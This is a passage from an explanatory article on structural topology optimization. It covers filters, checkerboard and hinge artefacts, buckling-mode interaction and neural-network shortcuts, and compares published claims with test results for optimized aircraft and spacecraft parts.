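The program draws the densities after every iteration. The first few pictures are blurred, with dark bands along the top and bottom near the middle of the beam, where bending compresses and stretches the material most. The upper corners above the supports carry almost no load and fade early. The material between the bands carries the load from the middle to the supports and holds the top and bottom apart. It stays grey for longer, then gathers into separate diagonal bars over the following iterations. By then the layout is largely settled, and the remaining iterations mostly sharpen edges.

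The calculation ends when no density changes by more than 0.01, a criterion that Sigmund calls "sloppy". An online tutorial, *Topology optimization of an MBB beam*, limits the calculation to 94 iterations for this beam. The finished design is a truss, with bars along the top and bottom and diagonals between them. An engineer would recognize it as a bridge, although the program has no built-in concept of a bar.

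The layout does not depend on square elements. *HoneyTop90* (2022) repeats the example with hexagonal elements at three resolutions, up to 300 × 100, and reports the same arrangement of bars each time as long as the filter is on. The updated program in *A new generation 99 line Matlab code for compliance Topology Optimization* (Ferrari and Sigmund, 2020) runs 2.55 to 5.5 times as fast as a 2011 version on grids of 30,000 elements or more. Researchers still publish programs of this length, most recently *topAC99* (2026).

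Small changes to the task can change the shape a good deal. With three extra lines of code, Sigmund's program handles two load cases (sets of forces that act at different times) by minimizing the sum of their compliances. In his example, a square bracket gets one frame when it carries a single downward load and a different one when it must also carry an upward load at another corner. A few more lines keep a circular area empty, for instance for a pipe, and the bars then run around it.

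### Why the results look like bone

Optimized parts often look as if they grew. In Michell's frames, the members follow the directions of greatest stretching and compression, which usually curve near a load or support. A score based only on stiffness and volume doesn't penalize a bar for being curved. The amount of material in each member also depends on the force it carries, so a thick member near a support can divide into thinner ones that spread towards the loads, like the branches of a tree.

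However, part of the resemblance comes from the calculation. In *On the (non-)optimality of Michell structures*, Sigmund, Aage and Andreassen (2016) optimized the same three-dimensional bracket on a series of finer and finer grids. The coarsest grid (16 × 32 × 4 elements) produced branching bars, while the finest (96 × 192 × 24) produced thin sheets. The coarse design's compliance was 34% higher. A coarse grid can't represent a thin wall, so the program makes bars instead. Setting a minimum thickness has the same effect.

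Sheets are stiffer than bars because material in a sheet resists forces in more than one direction, while a bar works only along its length. Michell had shown that the best frame for transmitting a twist between two points is a sphere of crossing spiral bars. When Sigmund and colleagues gave the computer the same task with a grid of about six million elements, it produced a closed shell. For a material with metal-like properties, the shell was 39% stiffer than the theoretical value for Michell's sphere. They say closed-walled designs look boring from the outside, and they list good reasons to prefer open frames despite their lower stiffness, including that thin sheets tend to buckle.

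The same difference applies to bone, which is not the stiffest structure for its weight. People came to think that bone is optimized for its loads because much of its inside is a lattice of struts that follow the main lines of stress. Sigmund and colleagues recall an earlier study in which Sigmund searched for the stiffest possible porous material and always got closed walls. Open, bone-like structures appeared only when he also required the material to let a fluid through, as bone must to transport nutrients, and this reduced one measure of stiffness by up to 57%. Other needs therefore probably explain much of bone's open form. An open lattice in a bracket may result from a coarse grid or a minimum thickness, so its likeness to bone alone is not evidence that the bracket is a good design.

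In the 1990s Mike Xie and Grant Steven developed evolutionary structural optimization, which removes the material that contributes least. Despite the name, the method has no population and no random mutation. The science magazine Cosmos reports that the shape they calculated for an object hanging in air was practically identical to a cherry.

### A wing with a billion elements

An aircraft wing is tens of metres long, but many of its walls are only millimetres thick, so a coarse grid cannot represent the structure engineers use. In *Giga-voxel computational morphogenesis for structural design* (2017), Niels Aage and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark divided the inside of a wing into more than a billion small blocks, about a million times as many as in Sigmund's half beam, and optimized them together on a supercomputer.

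Conventional wings have long spars running from root to tip, with fairly straight ribs across them. The optimized wing had curved and diagonal ribs and much finer detail, and the researchers compared its interior to the bone inside a bird's beak. They estimated it would weigh 2 to 5% less than current designs, which would save about 40 to 200 tonnes of fuel per aeroplane per year.

The wing existed only as a calculation. Aage told Cosmos that it "would be very hard to construct with current technologies", and hoped that engineers would use parts of it, such as the curved ribs. The saving of a few per cent is modest for a search with so much freedom, which suggests that conventional wings are already close to what this kind of calculation can achieve. It could easily disappear once engineers added the joints, access holes and extra thickness that a real wing needs.

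### What generative design software adds

Companies sell programs based on these methods under the name generative design. The user marks the surfaces that must stay, such as bolt holes, and the areas that must stay empty, then enters the loads, the material and the goal. Many programs can also account for how the part will be made, for example by avoiding cavities that a milling tool could not reach. They may run the calculation for several materials or manufacturing methods and offer a range of shapes. Finally, the software turns the blocky densities into a smooth surface that an engineer can edit.

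Most of this is work around the density method. The method saves an engineer a great deal of time, but the shape still depends on the loads and limits someone enters. COMSOL places such studies in the concept stage of a project, before detailed design. Bendsøe and Kikuchi gave their method much the same role in 1988.

### Neural networks trained on finished designs

Researchers have tried to skip most of the iterations by using neural networks. In *Optimize Any Topology*, Heyrani Nobari, Picard and colleagues (2025) present a diffusion model, the type of network used to generate images. They created random two-dimensional problems, solved them with SIMP, and collected 2.2 million optimized layouts. For about 894,000 of these, the data also included the loads, supports and amount of material. The network learned to start from random noise and remove it in steps until a layout for the stated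 problem remained. The paper reports that, for a grid of 256 × 256 elements, the network's 20 steps take about half a second on a graphics processor, while ordinary optimization takes about 68 seconds.

The network produces a picture resembling its training examples without calculating whether the part can carry its load. A small gap at a support can ruin a layout, and failures were common on unfamiliar problems, so Heyrani Nobari and colleagues recommend running 5 to 10 ordinary SIMP iterations afterwards. *Latent Space Diffusion for Topology Optimization* (Lutheran, Das and Tabarraei, 2025) instead gives its network more physical information from the start, as maps of the stress and strain energy.

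According to the published timings, *Optimize Any Topology* is 134 times as fast as SIMP. Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, tested how much of that speedup came from the network. Running both original programs on one computer gave a factor of 78.6. Replacing the SIMP program with an efficient version of the same algorithm reduced it to 18.6. That version still ran all 150 iterations, although it usually reached a design as stiff as the network's much earlier. Counting only the time to that point reduced the factor to 3.5, and it ranged from 1.5 to 3.5 across all their comparisons for single designs on this grid. This method favours SIMP, because they found the stopping point after the runs, and a user would not know when to stop.

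They also tested in detail a second neural method, which optimizes a network from scratch for each part. It took 2.0 to 6.5 times as long as efficient SIMP to reach the same stiffness. Of six other methods, two kept the advantage reported for them, one kept only a small part of it, one turned out slower, and two could not be compared fairly. One of the two that kept their advantage used a network within an ordinary optimization to reduce the number of iterations.

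## When is an optimized shape wrong because the calculation is wrong or too narrow?

An optimized shape can score well and still make a bad part. Sometimes the calculation is inaccurate and overstates the shape's stiffness or flexibility. In other cases the calculation is accurate but leaves out something the part has to do, such as resist a push from the side. Engineers can correct an inaccurate calculation with better mathematics, but a missing requirement has to come from someone who knows how people will use the part.

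### Squares that touch only at their corners

The best-known calculation error produces a checkerboard, with patches of alternating solid and empty squares in the finished beam. It appears when a user switches off the filter in a density program with square elements. *HoneyTop90* shows such patches in the standard beam on grids of 90 × 30 and 180 × 60 squares.

In reality, the solid squares would touch at points with no width, and the part would fall apart. But in the calculation, the usual square element exchanges forces with its neighbours only at its four corners, called nodes. Two solid squares that meet at a corner share a node, and the program passes the whole force through it. The program also keeps the edges of each element straight, so the material near the corner can't deform as it would in a real part.

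When a large checkerboard is stretched evenly in the model, the two solid squares that meet at each node pull on it equally in opposite directions, so the forces balance with each solid square stretched as much as it would be in a solid sheet. Half of the squares are solid, so the checkerboard appears to have half the stiffness of solid material. A uniform grey of density 0.5 has only one eighth with the usual penalty, *p* = 3. The checkerboard therefore seems four times as stiff as the grey for the same weight, so a search that rewards stiffness will produce it, although no real half-empty material could be that stiff in every direction.

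Researchers had identified this false stiffness by the mid-1990s. *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022) still gives it as the cause, although *Modular-topology optimization of structures and mechanisms with free material design and clustering* (2021) suggests there are probably several causes.

Engineers can expose the error in a checkerboard design by recalculating the same design with smaller elements. *Regularization of topology optimization problem by the FEM a posteriori error estimator* (2017) describes this test on a checkerboard of 8,192 elements that looked like a good structure on its original grid. Refining the grid to 256 times as many elements made the score worse. The score approaches its true value very slowly as the elements shrink, because the corner contacts are singular points, where the exact solution has no finite limit.

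One way to prevent checkerboards is to use better elements. Any two hexagons that touch share a whole edge, and the beam in *HoneyTop90* had no checkerboards with hexagonal elements, even without a filter. Square elements with extra nodes have edges that can bend, which makes the corner contacts less stiff. A program can also calculate the deformation on a finer grid than the one it uses for the densities.

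The usual cure is a filter. The teaching program in the previous section averages the slopes of neighbouring elements, while a density filter averages the densities themselves before the program calculates any stiffness. With that program's weights for the element itself, its four edge neighbours and its four diagonal ones, a solid square in a checkerboard gets a density of

(1.5 + 4 × 0.09)/(1.5 + 4 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.09) ≈ 0.48,

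and an empty one gets about 0.52. The pattern turns into a nearly uniform grey with one eighth of the solid stiffness, and its advantage disappears.

### Different grids, different shapes

In *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization*, Sigmund and Petersson discuss checkerboards together with mesh dependence. Mesh dependence means that with smaller elements, the program often returns a different design, usually with more and thinner bars, rather than a sharper picture of the same one.

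More accurate elements don't fix this, because the fault is in the optimization problem itself. Splitting a thick bar into several thinner ones often makes a part slightly stiffer for the same weight. Any design can therefore be improved by adding finer detail, and the best would need infinitely fine detail, like Michell's frames with their infinitely many spokes. On any given grid, the design can only get as fine as the grid can represent.

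A filter of fixed width sets a lower limit on the size of details in the design. Bourdin (2001) proved that the filtered problem has at least one solution, though it may have several. The width has to stay the same in millimetres when the user refines the grid, so a radius of 1.5 elements on a 60 × 20 grid becomes 4.5 elements on a 180 × 60 grid. If the user leaves the radius at 1.5 elements, the finer bars can return.

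Even with a filter, the program can miss the best solution. *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* cites cantilever and standard beam examples in which the calculation found two different local optima for the same problem. So an engineer who gets different shapes from two runs can't assume that one is a mistake.

### Hinges with no width

A compliant mechanism, such as a gripper cut from one piece of plastic, moves by bending and has no separate joints. The optimization program searches for a layout in which a push at the handle moves the jaws farthest, so a joint that turns freely scores very well.

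In the model, two solid elements that touch at only one corner act as a hinge, because the single node they share can transmit force but can't resist rotation. That would take at least two shared nodes some distance apart. In a real gripper, a contact with no width would break. If the manufacturer thickens it, it resists bending and stress concentrates there. Corner contacts make the model overestimate the stiffness of a checkerboard and the flexibility of a mechanism.

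An ordinary filter doesn't reliably remove these hinges, because a narrow strip of grey elements can still act as a hinge. A robust formulation works better. In each iteration, the program makes three versions of the design from the filter's blurred densities. It might count everything above a density of 0.5 as solid for the intended shape, above 0.7 for a slightly thinner one, and above 0.3 for a slightly thicker one. It then calculates how each version performs and adjusts the design to improve the worst result.

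A one-point hinge disappears in the thin version, which disconnects the jaws from the handle and ruins the score. The program has to replace the hinge with a strip that is long enough to bend and thick enough to survive some thinning. This method needs up to three times as much calculation, but it also allows for machines that make parts slightly too thick or too thin. Lohn's group protected its antennas similarly, by varying the joint angles at random and keeping only each antenna's worst score.

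### An ideal strut and a sideways force

All these cures make the calculation more accurate, but an accurate calculation covers only the loads and limits that somebody enters. Consider a steel strut 200 mm long and 10 mm square, fixed at one end, with a force of 100 newtons pushing along its length at the other. No other arrangement of the same amount of steel between those two ends would be stiffer under this load. Steel has a stiffness *E* of about 200,000 N/mm², and the strut's cross-section *A* is 100 mm², so it shortens by

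*FL*/(*EA*) = (100 × 200)/(200,000 × 100) = 0.001 mm.

Now let the same force act sideways at the free tip. The deflection depends on the second moment of area, *I* = 10⁴/12 ≈ 833 mm⁴, which measures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending:

*FL*³/(3*EI*) = (100 × 200³)/(3 × 200,000 × 833) ≈ 1.6 mm.

The tip moves 1,600 times as far, and the highest stress rises from 1 to 120 N/mm². For any square strut of length *L* and width *b*, the ratio of the deflections is 4(*L*/*b*)², so doubling the slenderness quadruples the ratio.

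If the end load is the only load case, the sideways weakness does not affect the score. Bracing against a sideways force would add weight without improving the result, so the program removes it. The same thing happens when a bracket's designer enters the working load but forgets the forces during transport and assembly, or the impact of a dropped spanner. Designers can fix this by adding load cases, as in Sigmund's two-load bracket, but only for loads they anticipate.

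The score can also leave out the way the part fails, even when the load case is correct. Compliance adds up the deformation of the whole part, so a very high stress in a tiny area hardly changes it. In an L-shaped bracket, the stiffest layout often keeps a sharp inside corner, where the calculated stress rises without limit as the elements shrink. A user can limit the stress, but this requires a separate limit for every element, which programs usually combine into one.

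Stress peaks matter most when a load repeats, because fatigue cracks tend to start at those peaks. In welded steel, the number of load cycles before failure falls roughly with the cube of the stress range. Doubling that range cuts the part's life to about one eighth, even if the part can easily carry the load once.

Buckling is missing from an ordinary stiffness calculation as well. The strut above buckles under an end load of

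π²*EI*/(4*L*²) ≈ 10,300 N,

while an ordinary structural steel would need about 25,000 N on this cross-section before it yielded. The stiffness calculation assumes that deflection stays proportional to load. At 10,300 N it predicts a shortening of about 0.1 mm and gives no sign that the strut is about to fold. Optimized parts often contain slender bars or thin sheets, so this omission can be serious.

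### Several ways to buckle at once

A program can take buckling into account by also solving

**K***φ* = −λ**G***φ*.

Here **K** is the stiffness matrix and **G** describes how the stresses already in the part change its stiffness. Each solution gives a buckling mode *φ*, the shape into which the part can buckle, and the factor λ by which the load must grow before it does. The lowest λ limits the load that a part without imperfections can carry.

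The program raises the lowest factor by reinforcing the part against the corresponding buckling mode, often with material from elsewhere, until another mode's factor is just as low. It then has to raise both. Prabha and Kumar (2026), in *Topology optimization with buckling constraints*, found three modes at the same load in their optimized wall reinforcement and four in a hinged plate under shear. *Revisiting topology optimization with buckling constraints* (2018) also describes a trade-off between buckling resistance and stiffness.

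Equal factors cause trouble for a gradient method because the lowest of several values has no single slope where two of them cross. Programs therefore replace the lowest value with a smooth approximation that usually includes the lowest 10 to 30 modes. Prabha and Kumar show how using a fixed number of modes can give a wrong slope. Their example has four factors, two fixed at 0.99 and two that vary with the design as 1 − √(*x*² + *y*²) and 1 + √(*x*² + *y*²). At *x* = *y* = 0, including all four gives the correct slope of zero. Including only three leaves out one of the second pair, and the slope can then point in any direction, depending on an arbitrary choice in the solver. Their program avoids this by choosing the number of modes again at each iteration.

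*Towards solving large scale topology optimization problems with buckling constraints* (2019) mentions work on an aircraft wing in which the designs were extremely sensitive to the number of modes.

Even with correct slopes, a design whose buckling loads coincide can be dangerous to build. The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter had developed a general theory of how small imperfections lower buckling loads. According to Bushnell's *Buckling of Shells* (1981), Koiter and Skaloud warned in 1962 that structures might be especially sensitive to imperfections if they buckled locally and as a whole at the same load. But designers of thin structures usually aimed to make those loads equal, an approach critics later called "naive".

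Arnold van der Neut of Delft confirmed the warning with a simple model column, made of two flat flanges held apart by webs. The whole column can bow, or the flanges can ripple. A rippled flange still carries load, but it is 41% as stiff against further compression as a flat one.

Suppose a designer has made the column bow and its flanges ripple at the same load. When the column reaches that load and starts to bow, the flange on the inside of the bend takes more compression and ripples, while the other stays flat. The rippled flange keeps only 41% of its stiffness, so the column's bending stiffness falls to 2 × 0.41/(1 + 0.41), or 58% of its original value. The load at which a column bows is proportional to its bending stiffness, so this one can support only 58% of the load already on it, and it collapses suddenly. If the flanges are slightly wavy from the start, they lose stiffness earlier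 and the column fails at a lower load, which can fall towards 41% of the perfect column's failure load as the waviness grows.

Each kind of buckling is less dangerous on its own. A flat plate can carry more load after it ripples, and a column that bows can still carry roughly the same load. *Mode Interaction in Structures* (Byskov, 2004) describes the same effect in a truss column that J. M. T. Thompson and G. W. Hunt analysed. Buckling of the individual members or of the whole column is harmless alone, but the two together make the column sensitive to imperfections.

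Buckling can combine with yielding in much the same way. Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala (2016), in *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints*, modelled a square strut fixed at one end and chose its strength so that it would yield and buckle at the same load. One version was 20 times as long as it was wide, like the 200 mm strut above. In their simplest formula, a strut that leans by an angle θ₀ before loading carries the fraction

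tanh[α(θ − θ₀)]/(α sin θ)

of its design load when it has tilted to an angle θ, with α = 80 for these proportions. If θ₀ is 0.005 radians, which puts the tip of a 200 mm strut 1 mm out of line, the largest value this fraction reaches is about 0.55. The strut loses 45% of its strength to a lean that is hard to see. For a strut only 10 times as long as it is wide, α is 40 and the loss is about 33%. When Kouhia and colleagues made low sensitivity a goal alongside low material cost, the search preferred thick struts of weak material.

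Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Bushnell reports that Crawford and Hedgepeth examined lattice columns and sandwich panels and found only a small penalty for making the loads equal, though a designer still needs a margin for unknown imperfections. Byskov adds that early analyses of truss columns exaggerated the effect because they ignored the continuity of the flanges. He also says the "naive" design may still be the best.

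More recent work is less reassuring about hollow struts. Shen and Wadee (2017), in *Imperfection sensitivity of thin-walled rectangular hollow section struts susceptible to interactive buckling*, calculated that struts with similar local and overall buckling loads are very sensitive to both local and overall imperfections, and that an existing design method could overestimate their strength. Physical tests also support the concern. In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico and colleagues (2001) compressed five optimized aluminium panels until they collapsed. Buckling modes interacted in all of them, sometimes with violent and unpredictable results.

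Designing a part to have equal buckling loads may therefore be reasonable, but the load calculated for a perfect part is too high. Thompson and Lewis found that when imperfections are small, it is better to design van der Neut's column to bow at a slightly lower load than the one at which its flanges ripple.

Equal buckling loads also leave no reserve for errors in the formulas, because an overestimate in any one of them makes the whole design too weak. Bushnell describes a cylinder with internal rings that an optimization program had made as light as possible for an outside pressure of 1,820 pounds per square inch. The program used simple formulas for several kinds of buckling, and the design was at the limit for four of them. A more accurate model, which let the cross-sections of the rings deform, predicted buckling at 1,646 pounds per square inch, almost 10% lower, even for a perfect cylinder.

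A more direct remedy is to optimize how a structure behaves after it starts to buckle. *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames* (2025) does this by calculating whether the load the structure can carry rises or falls as buckling begins. Its examples are two-dimensional trusses and frames, and it discusses applying the method to large density-based designs only as a future possibility.

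### Neural networks trained on pictures of parts

The conventional methods described so far at least calculate how the part deforms. Many neural networks for topology optimization learn from finished layouts and produce a new one without that calculation. *On the use of Artificial Neural Networks in Topology Optimisation* (Woldseth, Aage and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 111 articles on neural networks in the field and found few real breakthroughs. Two of the four reviewers, Aage and Sigmund, had developed conventional methods that such networks were supposed to replace, but anyone can repeat the test behind the review's main objection.

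They optimized a small part on a grid of 32 × 32 elements, fixed along its left side and loaded at the top right corner. They then weakened two elements in its central bar. Pictures of the original and weakened designs differed by an average of only 0.14%, but the compliance rose from 90.0 to 101.6. When they converted the grey elements to solid or empty ones, as a manufacturer would have to, the bar broke completely. The pictures still differed by less than 0.4%, but the compliance was three times as high, at 199.5 instead of 66.2. Closing such a gap would barely improve the score of a network trained to minimize differences between pictures.

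Published neural networks have sometimes produced structures with disconnected members. One described by Woldseth and colleagues did so on test problems very similar to its training problems, even though it used 80,000 optimized structures for training and validation, all with the same supports. A later network used 330,000 structures and made smaller errors on average, but its worst designs were also disconnected. Researchers first had to optimize every training structure by conventional means, which probably explains why most of these networks handled fewer than 4,000 elements and none handled more than 26,000. Conventional programs had handled structures with two billion elements.

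Some networks in the review produced fewer gaps because their training also penalized poor physical performance. But each check required a finite element calculation, which made training much slower.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has addressed part of the criticism. The network in *Optimize Any Topology* was trained on a much wider range of problems than variations on one beam, and its published timings are for a grid of 65,536 elements. In the 2022 review, the networks that replaced the whole optimization had reached at most 26,000 elements. Both figures are far below two billion. The *Optimize Any Topology* network still needs a few ordinary optimization iterations at the end to repair its layouts, as did one of the networks in the review.

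Yang and Wang measured much smaller speed advantages in 2026, which supports the reviewers' complaint that published claims oversold the networks. Woldseth and colleagues had seen more promise in using a network inside an ordinary optimization. They pointed to versions where the network learns during the run and the program still checks some iterations with a full calculation. One of the few methods that held up in Yang and Wang's tests also uses a network inside an ordinary optimization.

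## What happened when optimized parts were built and loaded?

Building and loading a part can expose a bad calculation or a forgotten requirement, but published accounts of optimized parts mix several kinds of evidence. Some weight savings are only calculated. In a proof test, an engineer applies the specified load and checks that the part survives. A test to failure increases the load until the part bends permanently or breaks, so it also measures how much strength the part has beyond the specified load.

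### Wing ribs for the A380

A wing's ribs run from front to back inside it and hold its skin in shape. Engineers used topology optimization on the leading-edge ribs of the A380, the double-deck airliner that first flew in 2005. Palmer reports in *virtual engineering gives Airbus jumbo more lift* that the Aerostructures business of BAE Systems used the commercial program OptiStruct to find where each rib needed material. The ribs became trusses instead of the conventional plates with horizontal and vertical stiffeners.

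The engineers used the program's output as a layout, then set the thickness and exact outline of each member with separate sizing and shape optimization. Slender members need this step because a stiffness calculation does not account for buckling.

Reports of the weight saving differ widely. Kocvara's *Design of ribs in the leading edge of Airbus A380* (2003) reports 15 to 20% for two ribs whose layout came from a different program, with 15,000 elements and two load cases. *Mathematics onboard* (2009), from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU), whose mathematicians worked on the A380 with the aerospace company EADS, reports 33%. Thue (2010), an engineer at the company that makes OptiStruct, reports over 40%, or 1,100 pounds (500 kg), for 13 ribs that five engineers designed in seven weeks.

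The percentages probably differ because Kocvara compares the ribs with a "traditional design" and Thue with a "baseline design", which may have been an early, heavy draft. The most useful figure comes from Rob Bray, the deputy head of engineering for the A380 wing at Airbus, who says in *Supersize Wings* that the trussed ribs saved "several hundred kilograms". This is consistent with the 500 kg figure. The ribs went into service with the aircraft, but the saving is an estimate because it depends on a comparison with conventional ribs that Airbus probably never built.

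Even 500 kg is less than 0.1% of the 600 tonnes that Bray gives as a possible take-off weight. Bray also describes control systems that reduce the load on the wing by moving its flaps and pumping fuel between its tanks. These systems saved more than two and a half tonnes, about five times as much as rearranging the ribs.

### Seven hundred brackets

In June 2013 General Electric (GE) and the online engineering community GrabCAD invited anyone to redesign a titanium bracket for a jet engine. Maintenance crews use the bracket when they service the engine, and it does nothing in flight. *GE Jet Engine Bracket Challenge* (Morgan, Levatti and colleagues, 2014) reports about 700 entries from 320 designers.

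The new bracket had to fit inside the outline of the old one, have walls at least 0.050 inches (1.27 mm) thick and carry four different loads. According to *The GE Aircraft Engine Bracket Challenge*, by Carter, Erno and colleagues, the judges ranked the entries by volume and checked them one by one, starting with the lightest. They rejected any entry that stuck out of the old outline. For the others, they calculated the stresses under all four loads and disqualified any bracket whose highest stress exceeded 131,000 pounds per square inch (903 N/mm²), at which the titanium alloy yields. Many light entries failed this check, and some of their designers had clearly never done the calculation. The judges stopped when ten entries had passed.

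GE printed those ten brackets in titanium. According to GE (2013), engineers pulled each one in a testing machine with between 8,000 and 9,500 pounds of force, about the weight of four tonnes. One bracket failed, and the other nine went on to a twisting test. Carter and colleagues add that the judges plotted each bracket's movement against the load. The plot is a straight line until some of the metal stretches permanently, after which the bracket no longer springs back fully when the load comes off. The top three showed no measurable permanent deformation, but some of the others did.

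All ten brackets had passed the same calculation, so it was too optimistic for some of them. The metal does not seem to have been at fault, because test bars printed next to the brackets yielded at the stress the judges had assumed.

GrabCAD (2013) announced that GE had tested the parts to failure. Carter and colleagues describe a procedure closer to a proof test, which applies the specified loads and checks for damage. It shows that the winning bracket could carry those loads, but not how much more it could have carried.

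The winner, by the Indonesian engineer M Arie Kurniawan, weighed 327 g, 84% less than the original's 2,033 g. Part of this saving was possible because GE had chosen a bracket that its engineers already knew was heavier than necessary. The winning shape also drew heavily on ordinary engineering. GE reports that Kurniawan based it on the H-beam, a standard section in steel construction, because H-beams can handle both vertical and horizontal loads.

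For comparison, Morgan and colleagues generated a design automatically by filling the permitted space with material, applying all four loads and running a SIMP optimization. The result had about 8% of the original's mass, half as much as Kurniawan's bracket, but the calculated stress near the pin and the rear bolt holes was far above the yield point. Such small areas of high stress barely affect a score based on stiffness. The lighter contest entries of a similar shape avoided the problem by having the upper surface sit lower near the pin, and one of the finalists also had a sturdy horizontal leg extending from the bolt hole.

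Ten entrants named the optimization software or algorithm they had started from, and their brackets weighed from 13 to 61% as much as the original. That is a wide range for one problem, and much of it must come from what each designer did after the optimization. One of the ten used a modern evolution strategy, a descendant of the method that Rechenberg and Schwefel tried on their hinged plate. That bracket weighed 23% as much as the original, and its reported stress was within the limit.

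Carter and colleagues calculate what the winning bracket would save if GE adopted it, but they don't report that GE did. A few years later, in *Readying the first additive manufactured part for the GEnx engines* (2018), GE Aerospace announced that the US Federal Aviation Administration had approved a different printed bracket, a cobalt-chrome production part for the system that opens an engine's doors. It was 10% lighter than the conventional one.

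### Two partitions with one name

Airbus's best-known optimized part is a wall between the passenger seats and the galley of an A320. In some cabins the wall holds a folding crew seat, so it has to support the seat and its occupant in a crash. Airbus developed the new version with the design software maker Autodesk. According to Architizer's *Bionic Partition*, Autodesk's studio The Living wrote an algorithm modelled on slime mould, which connects its food sources by a few paths but keeps some spares in case one is damaged. Optimizing only for stiffness would usually remove such spares.

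Airbus (2016) reported that the new partition was 45%, or 30 kg, lighter than the old one, which implies weights of about 37 kg and 67 kg. The parts were printed in Scalmalloy, an aluminium-magnesium-scandium alloy that the Airbus subsidiary APWorks had developed for printing. In January 2016, Airbus reported that the partition had passed a first phase of testing and would make a test flight on an A320 within the year (Airbus, 2016).

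The partition then fell behind schedule. In slides from May 2016, Peter Sander, who led Airbus's work on new technologies, planned to have printed parts of this kind on a test aircraft in about the last quarter of 2018. In the same slides, *The future of ALM 3D Printing*, Sander (2016) called a 50% weight reduction for the partition "possible & demonstrated". A year later, APWorks (2017) gave the reduction as 44% and the forward load as 9 g, nine times the weight of everything attached to the wall. Two years after the unveiling, an article in the magazine of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) reported that the Airbus group was still perfecting the design.

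Aviation rules set two crash loads. Heavy items in a cabin must at least withstand a steady forward load of 9 g. A seat occupied during take-off and landing must also survive a sudden deceleration that peaks at 16 g. Architizer describes the printed partition as "currently undergoing 16G crash testing" but gives no result.

The "Bionic Partition" that entered service on the A320 in April 2021 was a flat panel, not the printed lattice. *Airbus installs innovative Bionic Partitions in A320s* (Gavine, 2021) describes a panel made by the cabin supplier Bucher, with a honeycomb core between layers of carbon fibre. The designers varied the direction of the fibres, in some places only locally, and kept the panel the same thickness throughout. It weighs over 30% less than a conventional partition, carries a crew seat and emergency equipment, and had to withstand more than 16 g to gain approval. The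 printed lattice appears never to have entered service, though the shared name makes the two easy to confuse.

### Goddard's evolved structures

The most fully documented tests come from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where engineer Ryan McClelland uses commercial generative design software to make mounts and brackets for scientific instruments. He calls the results "evolved structures" and the software "AI", though the core of the process is topology optimization and involves no random mutation.

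As with other generative design software, the engineer first marks the surfaces to keep and the spaces to leave empty, such as the path of a light beam or the room a technician needs to turn a wrench. McClelland's *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications* explains how to set the loads before they are known. The engineer adds up the masses the part will carry, adds 20% for the part itself and looks up the acceleration for that total. For two components of 5 and 10 kg, the total is 18 kg and the table gives about 32 g. The program applies this acceleration in three directions, each as a separate load case.

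Engineers usually aim for the greatest stiffness at a chosen mass. That mass can be a fifth of the mass the part supports, or between a third and a half of the mass of an existing conventional part. The engineer may have to try several values until the design "looks good".

The software divides the space into small cubes, which are too coarse to show high stresses near the bolts, so the guide requires a separate calculation with smaller elements before anyone makes the part. The engineer shrinks the elements until shrinking them further changes the answer by no more than 5 or 10%. Flight parts also go to specialists for a more extensive analysis.

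### A bracket for a balloon telescope

McClelland's *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* describes one part in detail, a bracket for a 1.35 kg mirror assembly on EXCITE. EXCITE is a balloon-borne telescope for studying the atmospheres of planets around other stars. The bracket had to survive accelerations of 10 g vertically and 3 g sideways when the parachute opened. Its lowest natural frequency, the slowest rate at which it vibrates by itself, had to be above 100 Hz so that the telescope's cooling machine would not make it shake. The target mass was 0.2 kg.

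A senior designer drew four versions over two days, and McClelland calculated their performance. The software then produced one shape for milling and one for printing, in about an hour of computing and half an hour of an engineer's time. The slides that accompany McClelland's *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* give the calculated results for all six:

| Design | Mass (kg) | Lowest frequency (Hz) | Highest stress (N/mm²) | Manufacture |
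|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, version 1 | 0.59 | 137 | 26.3 | Can be milled |
| Human, version 2 | 0.18 | 37 | 189 | Hard to mill, no quote |
| Human, version 3 | 0.27 | 65 | 103 | Hard to mill, no quote |
| Human, version 4 | 0.18 | 108 | 60.7 | Cannot be milled or printed |
| Software, milled | 0.20 | 147 | 14.8 | $1,000, three days |
| Software, printed | 0.20 | 177 | 11.2 | $2,000, three weeks |

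McClelland's claim of a threefold improvement compares the software's designs with version 3. Dividing frequency by mass gives 240 Hz/kg for version 3, about 740 for the milled design and 885 for the printed one. But version 3 is a weak baseline, since its 65 Hz was far below the required 100. Version 4 met both the frequency and mass targets at 600 Hz/kg, and the milled design beats it by less than a quarter. McClelland leaves version 4 out because nobody could make it, which is a fair reason to reject it as a bracket. But version 4 shows that the designer had found a shape with nearly the right performance within two days, and another round might have made it manufacturable.

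Frequency divided by mass is also an odd measure of stiffness. The frequency of a mass on a spring rises with the square root of the spring's stiffness, so doubling the frequency takes four times the stiffness. Here the bracket acts as the spring, and the mass is mostly the mirror assembly, which is the same for every bracket. The milled design is therefore about (147/65)² ≈ 5 times as stiff as version 3 and (147/108)² ≈ 1.9 times as stiff as version 4.

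Version 1 is the fairest comparison, because a workshop could have made it and it met the frequency requirement. The milled design is about 15% stiffer than version 1 and has a third of the mass, which agrees with the mass savings of "up to two-thirds" that NASA quoted for McClelland's parts in general. In the same article, NASA said that stresses are almost ten times lower than in an expert's design, which matches the ratio between version 3 and the printed bracket (103/11.2 ≈ 9). The printed bracket's highest stress is 43% of version 1's, and the milled bracket's is 56%.

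A comparison of one designer's work on one bracket can't establish how much better the software is in general, especially since the inventor of the new process also did the calculations for the old one. The difference in working time is so large that a stricter comparison would probably still show one, but it excludes the time spent learning the software and developing the guide.

### On the shaker and in the testing machine

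McClelland had two brackets milled from ordinary aluminium and two printed to a single design in different aluminium alloys. Three of the four were tested on a vibration table, where the lowest frequency came within 3% of the calculated value. The calculation predicted stiffness very well, and the printed bracket was stiffer than the milled ones, as expected.

The same calculation greatly underestimated strength. When the engineers loaded brackets until they failed, the failure loads were generally more than three times as high as predicted. The error is on the safe side, and McClelland attributes it to using the stress at the worst point of the model as the limit. That point is usually right next to a bolt, and the rest of the part is under much less stress.

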